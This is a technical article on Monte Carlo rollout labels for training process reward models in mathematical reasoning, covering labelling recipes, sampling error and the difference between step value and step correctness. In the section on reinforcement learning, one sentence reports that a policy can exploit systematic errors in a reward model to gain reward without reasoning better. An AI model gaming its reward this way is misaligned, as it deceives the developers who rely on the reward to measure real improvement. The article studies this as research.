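# Monte Carlo rollout labels for training process reward models

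## Step-level reward models and where their labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of written reasoning, most often a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers train it on solutions whose steps are already labeled good or bad. People or another language model can write those labels. For Monte Carlo rollout labels, a language model instead finishes the solution many times from the step in question, and a program counts how many attempts reach the known right answer. The step gets a high label if most of them do, and nobody reads the step itself to assign the label.

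### Scoring answers and scoring steps

A program can easily check the final answer to a math problem, but a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example. Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model first worked out, correctly, that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but justified this step with the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

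A *step* is one segment of a solution, usually a line or a paragraph. A *prefix* is the problem plus every step up to and including the current one. The *policy* is the model that writes the solutions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next step.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) takes a problem q and a whole solution x and estimates the probability that the final answer is right, p = ORM(q, x). A PRM outputs a number for each step, p_t = PRM([q, x_{1:t−1}], x_t), where x_{1:t−1} denotes the steps before step t. (The notation is from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024).) ORM labels are easy to produce, since a program can compare each sampled answer with the reference answer. The mask solution would get a 1 from this comparison, but a person labeling each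 line would give the first line a 1 and the second a 0.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the outcome-based version, the model started from five worked examples, then repeatedly sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. In the process-based version, it trained on the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by either a majority vote over the final answers or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

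The team reported the share of the 1,319 test problems with a wrong final answer. They also reported "trace error", the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

| What the policy trained on | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
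| Human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produce nearly equal final-answer accuracy but differ in reasoning errors, even when an ORM selects the solutions. The experiment can't clearly separate the PRM from the ORM, however. Trace error was 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, but the ranges were 0.5–6.5% and 0.6–8.3%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to mark an error. The PRM was also trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions and initialized from the ORM's parameters.

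Oddly, the outcome reward model's (ORM's) predictions at each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

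How often a solution with a right answer contains a wrong step depends on the problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions with right answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (high-school competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). GSM8K was therefore about the most favorable dataset for answer-based labels in a comparison with step-based labels.

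### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a PRM is *best-of-N* selection, in which the policy samples N complete solutions to a problem and the PRM selects the one it scores highest. The usual baseline is *majority vote*, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. It requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for computer programs.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the strongest early case for PRMs this way. The OpenAI team used models fine-tuned from GPT-4, moved from GSM8K to MATH, and paid for far more annotation. In May 2023 they released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The 2024 conference version reports 72.4%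 for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of samples.

Lightman and colleagues point out that those two reward models had learned from different solutions; the ORM's training set was about ten times larger. So they ran a controlled comparison in which smaller reward models all trained on the same solutions and the large PRM replaced the human labellers. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Because the labels came from a PRM, this comparison tests the form of the feedback more than human judgement.

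A search procedure can also use a PRM before a solution is complete, by extending several partial solutions, scoring each new step and continuing from the best. Wu (2025), in the reward-model survey *Sailing by the Stars*, groups best-of-N and tree search as ways to use more computation at inference without changing the policy. Scoring earlier does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues reranked after every step at test time, final-answer error was one or two percentage points higher than when they reranked full solutions.

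The remaining use, as a reward in reinforcement learning, changes the policy. With an outcome reward, a solution gets a single score at its end, and the training algorithm has to work out which steps deserved it. A PRM can instead reward each step. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a PRM trained on rollout labels this way, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, against 81.8% with an ORM as the reward, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, against 31.3%. However, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors in the PRM and gain reward without reasoning any better.

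### Testing whether the model finds the mistake

Best-of-N evaluation grades only the final answer, so a PRM that picked the mask solution would score a success. The result also depends heavily on which model generated the candidates. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, built ProcessBench to test PRM scores directly. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models, and the task is to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution computes x = 2 instead of x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though the solution is wrong.

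To turn PRM scores into a verdict, the tester sets a cut-off and reports the first step that falls below it. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for models with scalar scores by what worked best on the GSM8K part; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) simply uses 0.5. The benchmark then takes two accuracies. One, a_err, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step. The other, a_ok, is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The reported score is their harmonic mean:

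F1 = 2 · a_err · a_ok / (a_err + a_ok)

This F1 is the harmonic mean of a_ok and a_err, not of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that passes every solution has a_ok = 100% and a_err = 0, so its F1 is zero. A model that scores 90% on sound solutions and 30% on flawed ones has an F1 of 45%, while a plain average would give 60%.

### Where the labels can come from

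Human annotation needs people who can follow the mathematics, and they quickly become scarce as problems get harder. Even on grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the choice of label source as a trade-off between fidelity and scale, in which human labels are faithful but expensive.

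An *LLM judge* is a large language model that a developer asks whether a step is correct. It needs no annotators and, in principle, no reference answer, but it must be good at finding mistakes. Early in 2024, LLM judges looked unpromising for mathematics. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cited studies in which prompted models were bad at checking the work of equally capable ones. By December, performance depended on the model. Among three models that are now old, the average F1 on ProcessBench was 29.1 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 61.9 for GPT-4o, and 87.9 for o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

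Rollouts require a problem whose answer a program can check, a *completer* (the model that writes the continuations) that can solve the problem at least some of the time from a sound prefix, and a lot of computation. They don't require an expert or a good critic.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish correctness labels, which say whether the steps so far are right, from value labels, which say how likely the solution is to end well. Correctness labels normally come from people and judges, and value labels from rollouts. The two differ in the mask problem, where a completer that continues after the nonsensical line only has to copy the 12, so rollouts would probably result in a good label for that line.

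Rollout labels also depend on the model that samples the continuations, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes them as highly sensitive to it. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, automatically generated step labels can still be worse than those from judges and humans, though filtering by consensus helps.

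### From game search to rollout labels

The idea is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected total reward from following a given policy from that state onward. Monte Carlo methods estimate it by running the policy from that state many times and averaging the total rewards. Game programs have used the same method since 2006 in Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a board position partly by simulating games from it. Math-Shepherd cites tree search as its inspiration.

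A prefix of a solution corresponds closely to a position in a game, a finished solution to a finished game, and a right answer to a win. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward from a prefix is the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from it. Adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix, so the value of the new prefix is also the value of choosing that step.

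Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the final outcome after every step. Each step's label was the outcome of the one solution that contained it, which amounts to a rollout label with a single rollout. The newer Monte Carlo method draws several fresh continuations from each prefix, which gives a far less noisy estimate of the probability that the prefix leads to a correct answer.

Math-Shepherd (December 2023) was the first PRM trained on such labels at scale. Its developers sampled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, then used Llemma-7B, a small open model for mathematics, to generate eight completions from each step. In a best-of-256 test on 500 MATH problems, with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the PRM picked a correct answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions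 from DeepSeek-67B, its lead was smaller, at 47.0% compared with 45.3% for the ORM and 45.4% for majority voting.

Another group, mostly at Google, developed the method independently and published their version in February 2024 as MiPS (model-induced process supervision). They used PaLM 2 models and added Python programming tasks, where hidden test cases replace the known answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* reports gains over an outcome-trained verifier of 4.16 percentage points on MATH, but only 0.67 on GSM8K and 0.92 on the programming tasks. On MATH, MiPS still scored slightly below majority vote. The paper suggests as a possible reason that the verifier was a smaller model than the one that wrote the solutions.

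Both teams used their samples to train an evaluator that takes little compute to run. If Math-Shepherd's solutions were about as long as those in MiPS, which averaged 4.5 steps on GSM8K and 11 on MATH, labelling them took something like 30 million completions. Developers do this labelling once, and the trained PRM then scores every step of a new solution in a single pass through the network, without sampling. Rollouts can't score solutions to a new problem whose answer is unknown, because counting successes requires the answer.

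## Labelling each step by sampling completions

Because the labels come from counting right answers, a developer has to start with problems that have an answer key. The basic procedure has six parts:

1. Collect problems whose final answers a program can check.
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from the policy and remove duplicates.
3. Split every solution into steps.
4. Give the completer the problem and the solution up to the end of one step, and sample N continuations, called *rollouts*. Do this for every step.
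5. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the answer key.
6. Turn the number of successes into a label for the step.

The choice of problems affects the labels. If the completer can never solve a problem, every prefix gets a zero, including the correct ones. If it always solves the problem, it may well reach the right answer even from a prefix that contains a mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, a Google paper whose labelling algorithm is called OmegaPRM, therefore made 32 attempts at each of 12,000 MATH training problems and dropped the problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong.

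The completer has to sample at random. If it always took the most probable next token, all N rollouts from a prefix would be identical, and the count could only be 0 or N. Random sampling also lets the rollouts differ in method. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algebra problem where one rollout factorises and another substitutes.

The check compares the final answer with a reference answer for mathematics and runs the code for programming. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counted a completion of a programming problem as correct only if it passed every test case. Both kinds of check ignore everything between the prefix and the result, so a rollout that reaches the correct result through two mistakes that cancel out counts as a success.

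### Step value, soft labels and hard labels

Let q be the problem, x_{1:t} the solution up to and including step t, and a* the right answer. The *step value* is the probability that the completer reaches a* from there:

V_t = P(a = a* | q, x_{1:t})

Here, a is the final answer of one sampled rollout. The step value V_t depends on both the prefix and the completer, so a stronger completer will usually have a higher V_t from the same prefix.

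Nobody can observe V_t directly, so the developer estimates it from the N rollouts. If K_t of them succeed, the *soft label* is the success rate:

soft_t = K_t / N

The *hard label* records only whether there was any success at all:

hard_t = 1 if K_t ≥ 1, and 0 if K_t = 0

Both formulas are in the Math-Shepherd paper, where Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still uses both unchanged.

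The OmegaPRM team argues that in logical reasoning a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it reaches the right answer. A sound partial solution to a hard problem may have a low step value because the remaining work is difficult, and one success shows that the right answer is still reachable. The team disregards false positives, which are wrong steps from which a rollout succeeds anyway.

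An invented example illustrates the two labels. A shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, finds 15 faulty pens, and packs the rest in threes. How many packs does it fill? The answer is 27, since 96 − 15 = 81 and 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Suppose the policy writes the solution below, and the completer makes eight attempts to finish it from the end of each step.

| Step | What the policy writes | Is it right? | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
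|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 12 boxes with 8 pens in each. | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 × 8 = 96, so there are 96 pens. | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The 15 faulty pens have to come off the total. | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | 96 − 15 = 71. | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 71 ÷ 3 = 23 remainder 2, so the shop fills 23 packs. | Follows from the wrong 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 4, seven of the eight rollouts keep the 71 and end with 23 packs. One redoes the subtraction, gets 81 and reaches the correct answer, 27. That one success gives step 4 a hard label of 1, so the hard labels put the first error at step 5, one step too late.

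The soft labels fall from 0.875 to 0.125 at the incorrect step. Step 3 also scores below 1 even though it is correct, because one rollout went wrong later. Using soft labels to identify incorrect steps still requires deciding how large a drop counts as an error. Results differ between studies on which type of label trains the better reward model.

The labelling took 40 completions for one five-step solution to one easy problem.

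### Two labelling recipes

For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, for one epoch on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Each model generated 15 solutions per problem. After removing duplicates, the team had about 440,000 solutions and used LLemma-7B to generate eight completions from each step. They had fine-tuned their completers on MetaMath, an augmented set of training problems, so LLemma-7B had been trained on closely related material.

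In MiPS, solutions to GSM8K problems average 4.5 steps. At that length, labelling the steps of 30 solutions to one grade-school problem could take 1,080 completions before duplicates are removed.

Math-Shepherd trained its PRM on hard labels for convenience. With only two possible labels, it could use two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential" and train the PRM as an ordinary language model, without changing the architecture.

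In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on the Qwen team applied the same method to far more problems. They started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and generated six to eight solutions to each, using the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of two generations of Qwen mathematics models. They split each solution into steps at blank lines and ran eight completions from each step, using a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size as the one that generated the solution.

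Six to eight solutions for each of 500,000 problems is three to four million solutions in total. If they averaged ten steps, labelling three million of them with eight completions per step would take 240 million completions, about eight times the rough estimate for Math-Shepherd.

Matching the completer's size to the writer's makes soft labels hard to compare across models of different sizes. A soft label of 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model's solution estimates how often a 7-billion-parameter completer succeeds, while the same label on a larger model's solution estimates a larger completer's success rate. Both labels go into one training set as if they were on the same scale.

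Zhang and colleagues also deleted every step after the first one labelled 0. They argue that the validity of later steps no longer matters once a solution has gone wrong, and that keeping those steps might confuse the model. In the pens example, this rule would delete nothing because the first 0 falls on the last step. The faulty subtraction in step 4 would enter the training set labelled as a good step.

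This recipe uses many more problems than Math-Shepherd, with fewer solutions to each. Liu and colleagues stayed closer to Math-Shepherd's approach, sampling 30 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH. They removed duplicates and used the policy itself as the completer, which gave 388,000 training samples. They also set N to 8, as OmegaPRM did; the other common choice is 16.

### Where one step ends

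A model's solution is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the developer has to decide where to divide it into steps. Each additional step requires another N rollouts. Longer steps mean fewer rollouts, but the labels then locate an error less precisely.

*PDCR* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, lists the main ways to split a solution into steps. A developer can fine-tune the policy to write explicit markers such as "Step 1:", split the text where the policy's confidence in its next token changes, or apply a simple rule to the finished text. Rules are the most common choice, and they usually start a new step at every line break or after every sentence.

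Such rules depend on consistent formatting, which a model may not produce during reinforcement learning. *InfoDensity* (2026) therefore uses fixed chunks of 50 tokens instead of splitting at blank lines during training, although it still splits at blank lines when analyzing finished ProcessBench solutions.

The OmegaPRM team allowed any run of consecutive tokens to be a step, because Math-Shepherd's data had trained a useful PRM even though many of its steps weren't meaningful units. A cut could therefore fall in the middle of a sentence or an equation. Most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd had fewer than 20 steps, and the team aimed for 16 pieces per solution. They divided the average solution length by 16 and stopped searching for the first error once the remaining piece was shorter than the result. The resulting pieces had roughly the same spread of lengths as steps split by rule.

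When the PRM trained on this data weighted a vote over 64 Gemini Pro solutions to each MATH test problem, accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 67.2% for a PRM trained on data the team labelled using Math-Shepherd's method. This suggests that a PRM can still work well when solutions are cut into steps arbitrarily. It doesn't show that arbitrary cuts are as good as sensible ones, because OmegaPRM also selects the solutions to label differently.

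Liu and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the place of the cut matters and that line breaks are a poor guide to it, because a model is nearly always confident at a line break and so nothing is decided there. Their method, AdaptiveStep, cuts at tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. They set the threshold so that 2% of tokens became cuts, a figure taken from Daniel Kahneman's estimate of how much human thinking is deliberate. This is an odd basis for a language model setting, but the cuts fell in plausible places: inside mathematical expressions, at the choice of a noun, and just before the final answer.

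In best-of-N tests on GSM8K and MATH, one of their PRMs beat the released Math-Shepherd model and another open PRM in three of four settings, and building its training data took less than 70% of the resources. The other PRMs were trained on different solutions, so the gains can't all be attributed to where the solutions were cut into steps. The approach also works for text with no obvious steps, such as program code.

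The pens example shows how the position of a cut can change a label. If the policy had written steps 4 and 5 on one line, the completer would start only after "23 packs", all eight rollouts would fail, and the hard labels would identify the line that contains the mistake. If a cut fell just after "96 − 15 =", the prefix would still be sound and most rollouts would succeed. A cut one token later, after the wrong number, would expose the mistake. Coarse steps give the completer less chance to repair an error before the label registers it. Fine steps can locate the error at a single token, but they require many times more rollouts.

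### How much eight rollouts can tell

With N = 8, the soft label can take only nine values, and some of the variation between them is luck. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, which is the step value, then K follows a binomial distribution and the soft label has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18, so a step from which the completer succeeds half the time can easily get a label of 0.375 in one run and 0.625 in the next. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. It is 0.125 with 16 rollouts and 0.09 with 32.

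The formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is close to 0 or 1. Eight successes in eight rollouts give an estimated standard error of zero, but a step with a true value of 0.7 would produce that result about 6% of the time. Small drops in the observed rate may also be due to chance. In the pens example, the completer failed once in the 24 rollouts from the first three prefixes. Even if the true success rate from each prefix were 95%, the chance of at least one failure in 24 would be 71%.

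Hard labels have a different kind of sampling error, in which a correct step gets a label of 0 because all N rollouts fail. For a correct step with value p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is 17% at p = 0.2 and N = 8. The table gives this probability for three step values.

| Step value | Standard error of soft label, N = 8 | Hard label 0, N = 4 | Hard label 0, N = 8 | Hard label 0, N = 16 | Hard label 0, N = 32 |
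|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 17% chance of a mistaken 0 is for a single step, and the risk grows with each additional step. If a hard problem has five correct steps in a row and the completer succeeds 20% of the time from each, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them gets a 0. Under the Qwen team's deletion rule, that mistaken 0 also removes every good step after it.

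The same arithmetic applies to wrong steps, where the correct label is 0. If the true step value after step 4 of the pens solution is 0.125, all eight rollouts fail 34% of the time. So in about one labelling run in three, the hard labels would by chance have correctly put the error at step 4 instead of later.

Requiring two successes instead of one would correctly label step 4 of the pens solution 0, but raising the cut-off made PRMs worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They used three million training samples and raised the cut-off for a good step from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. As the cut-off rose, their PRMs got worse both at choosing among eight solutions and on ProcessBench, and they recommend treating a step as correct if any completion succeeds. One possible reason for the decline is that a higher cut-off mislabels more correct steps. By the binomial formula, for a correct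 step with a success rate of 20%, requiring two successes out of eight instead of one raises the chance of a false 0 from 17% to 50%.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) keeps the noisy labels but changes what the PRM learns from them. Ordinary training on soft labels treats K/N as the step value itself. The paper's model, BetaPRM, instead predicts a distribution over possible step values, described by its mean and a number for how tightly it clusters around that mean. Training favours distributions that make the observed count likely. A narrow distribution is penalised heavily if its mean is far from K/N, while a wide one can fit a larger range of counts.

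They trained it on a public dataset that reports the number of successes out of 16 for each prefix. They then tested best-of-16 selection with four base models on four benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics problems. Across the four models, accuracy averaged 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a PRM trained on K/N. Their selection rule also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come only from a better training target.

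The direct way to reduce sampling error is to sample more completions. Zhang and colleagues call estimates from eight completions "relatively crude", but doubt that using more would improve them enough to justify the extra computation. Ma and colleagues vary the number from 6, for steps whose value is soon clear, to 32, for steps whose value stays uncertain.

More rollouts can make hard labels less accurate. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared the results with rollout labels. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 completer and N = 4, 86% of the hard labels were correct. With a 13-billion-parameter completer, 85% were correct, against 75–76% for two older automatic methods that compare each step with the steps of a reference solution. The accuracy of the hard labels declined as N grew beyond 4, but the size of the decline is uncertain because the sample is small,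 with a standard error of nearly three percentage points on the 86%.

The decline is plausible, though, because more rollouts give a wrong step more chances to receive a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of receiving that label with eight rollouts and an 81% chance with 32. Wang and colleagues also attribute the decline to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N increased, since each additional rollout improves the estimate of the step value. But if a completer reliably reaches the right answer from a wrong step, the step value really is high, and more rollouts won't lower the label.

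## How rollout labels differ from judgements of correctness

A step's correctness and its step value are different properties. On easy problems they usually agree, because correct steps tend to lead to the right answer and mistakes tend to lead to a wrong one. When they disagree, the label is wrong as a judgement of the step's correctness. A *false positive label* marks a wrong step as good, and a *false negative label* marks a correct step as bad.

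### How the two come apart

Zheng and colleagues show a solution from ProcessBench in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model looks for the integer n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model subtracts a full turn and correctly gets cos 208°. Its third step omits a minus sign, claiming that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The fourth step validly replaces −28° with 28°, but the correct answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

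A completer that continues from the end of the third step may notice the error if it checks the sign, because the cosine of 208° is negative and the cosine of −28° is positive. It may then go back and find 152. If one of eight attempts does this, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1.

If the completer starts one step earlier, where everything is still correct, but tends to make the same mistake as the policy, all eight rollouts could end at 28. The correct second step would then get a 0, and the labels would place the error too early.

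A correct step can also be unhelpful. After reaching cos 208°, the model could have written cos 208° = 2cos² 104° − 1, which is true but doesn't help find n. Some rollouts would ignore the line and reach the answer, while others might build on it and fail, so the success rate would probably drop. The lower label is a mistake if the developer wants to find errors, but it is useful for guiding a search, because the line is a poor move.

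Rollouts have a harder time catching bad reasoning that doesn't change the final answer. The mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", came from grade-school arithmetic, but on harder problems the flaw is often a missing argument. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on errors in rollout labels, reproduces an olympiad problem that asks for all triples of positive integers with a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². The numbers 1, 2 and 3 work, since 1 + 8 + 27 = 36 = 6². A solution that tries a few small numbers, finds this triple and declares that there are no others (apart from reorderings) will match the answer key even though it hasn't ruled out other triples.

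The ProcessBench guidelines count this unsupported claim as an error. Besides miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, they list "completeness errors", where a solution leaves out a necessary condition or justification. Yet nearly every rollout that starts after the claim will end with the right triple, so the claim's soft label will be close to 1.

A wrong answer key can cause false negatives however good the completer is, because a rollout that solves the problem correctly counts as a failure and sound steps get zeros. Ding and colleagues' PRM got significantly worse after they added sets of synthetic problems to its training data, and they suspected that unsolvable problems and wrong reference answers were the cause. While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues also found solutions whose final answer disagreed with the key although the experts found no wrong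 step. They discarded these, which were under 1% of cases and mostly olympiad problems.

### Correctness or value

Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels train the wrong kind of model. They define a PRM as a model that judges whether the current step is correct, regardless of what follows. In their view, training on rollout labels instead produces a *value model*, which predicts whether the solution will reach a correct answer. They also object that soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, so the model learns a less clear distinction between good and bad steps.

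The mathematics of training supports this. Developers usually fit a PRM by minimising the cross-entropy between its score r and the label y. For a single step, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives this as

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

If a developer labelled the same prefix many times, the score with the lowest average loss would be the average label. With soft labels, that average is the step value V. (The squared error that Zhang and colleagues used for soft labels has the same minimum.) With hard labels, it is the probability of at least one success in N rollouts:

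1 − (1 − V)^N

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that this expression always rises with V. Hard labels therefore change the scale of the step values but not their order. With N = 8, a step value of 0.05 becomes 0.34, 0.2 becomes 0.83, and 0.5 becomes 0.996. A PRM that fitted its hard labels perfectly would still be a value model, but it would score most of the promising steps close to 1.

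Trained models don't fit their labels perfectly, and that can help. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained agreed with human step labels more often than with its own training labels. So even if the labels measure value, the trained model may measure something else.

Over a year before the Qwen team's criticism, Wang and colleagues had deliberately chosen to label steps by value. They wrote that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded outcome, so a step that could lead to one is a good step. They conceded that this definition introduces some noise, as there is in an ORM's training labels, which give full credit to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. But they said the resulting PRM still worked well.

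This defence is strong for best-of-N selection and search, where the user wants a right answer and a dead end should score low. It is weaker for finding mistakes. The measurement also differs from the definition, because rollouts check only whether an outcome is right, and the unsupported claim about the triples leads to an outcome that is right but not well-founded.

Value and correctness would mostly coincide for a completer that never made mistakes and never corrected errors in the text it was given. It would always succeed from a sound prefix and nearly always fail from one containing a wrong number. Real completers do make mistakes and sometimes correct earlier errors, which is most obvious on problems that they never solve, even from a sound prefix, or always solve, even from a wrong one.

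Human annotators may also judge steps by their value. The annotation manual of *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark that asks models to judge solutions to grade-school problems, defines positive and neutral steps as those from which the correct answer "remains attainable". This presumably means attainable by building on the step as written, since anyone who spots a mistake can go back and correct it. The manual also warns annotators that a solution with a correct answer may contain wrong steps and that they have to judge each step.

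The name "PRM" covers both kinds of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines PRMs by step correctness and notes that other work defines them as models that behave like value functions. The difference affects how a developer can use the scores, since it is reasonable to score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that step values can't be combined this way because each one already estimates how the rest of the solution will go, and the estimates depend on one another.

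Even a developer who wants to reward progress towards the answer may not want the raw step value. The alternative is the *advantage*, the change in value that a step brings:

A_t = V_t − V_{t−1}

In the pens example from the previous section, the soft label fell from 0.875 to 0.125 at the faulty subtraction, so the estimated advantage of that step is −0.75. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy is a valid process reward, meaning that the best policy under this reward is also the best policy for the original task. It also proves that using the raw value as the reward can favour a worse policy.

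The advantage still doesn't measure correctness. The useless but true line about cos 208° would get a negative advantage if it lowered the success rate, and a wrong step that the completer always repairs would get an advantage of about zero.

### What happens as the number of rollouts grows

More rollouts reduce the role of chance in the labels, but they don't make a step's value a better measure of its correctness. As N grows, a soft label approaches the step value. If the completer recovers from the false cosine identity 30% of the time, the label for that wrong step approaches 0.3. If it succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, the label for that step approaches 0.1. With unlimited sampling, the wrong step would reliably score higher than the correct one. Zhang and colleagues make the related point, in the conference version of their paper, that extra completions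 reduce the variance but can't eliminate completions that reach the right answer through false reasoning.

Hard labels behave worse because a wrong step becomes more likely to get a label of 1 as the number of rollouts grows. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that the step gets a label of 1 rises from 34% with 8 rollouts to 96% with 64. With more rollouts, this chance approaches 100% for any wrong step from which a rollout can reach the right answer.

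That would include practically every step, because a language model assigns some probability, however small, to every possible next token. Developers often exclude the least likely tokens, which makes some repairs impossible. Ding and colleagues, for example, sampled rollouts for their training data only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. But a repair that the completer makes once in a hundred attempts can easily remain possible after such a cut.

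Adding rollouts helps at first, because a correct step becomes less likely to fail in all of them. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 80% of steps are correct and the completer succeeds from each of them half the time. The other 20% are wrong and have a repair rate of 5%.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong steps labelled good | Correct steps labelled bad | Hard labels that match correctness |
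|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 59% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% | 91% |
| 8 | 34% | 0.4% | 93% |
| 16 | 56% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| 64 | 96% | under 0.1% | 81% |

Accuracy peaks at six rollouts and then falls towards 80%, the accuracy of labelling every step good.

Wang and colleagues found that hard-label accuracy on their 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps fell from 86% when they used more than four rollouts, which fits this pattern. The paper's later remark that annotation quality improves with N, the number of rollouts, can be true only of the soft labels, which kept getting closer to the human labels.

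Soft labels can approach human judgement when step values are near 1 for correct steps and near 0 for wrong ones. That is plausible when a 70-billion-parameter completer solves grade-school problems after training on an augmented version of the same dataset. On harder problems, the values of correct steps will often be far below 1, and the soft labels will converge to those lower values.

In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues expected that soft labels could be more accurate than hard labels, which were 86% accurate, but their PRMs performed about equally well with either. They suggested that the hard labels were already good enough. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference on their own, much larger dataset, but they thought both kinds of label were so noisy that the noise hid the difference. Once they removed the solutions on which an LLM judge disagreed with the rollouts, hard labels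 did better. Both explanations could be right, since Math-Shepherd's problems were easier on the whole.

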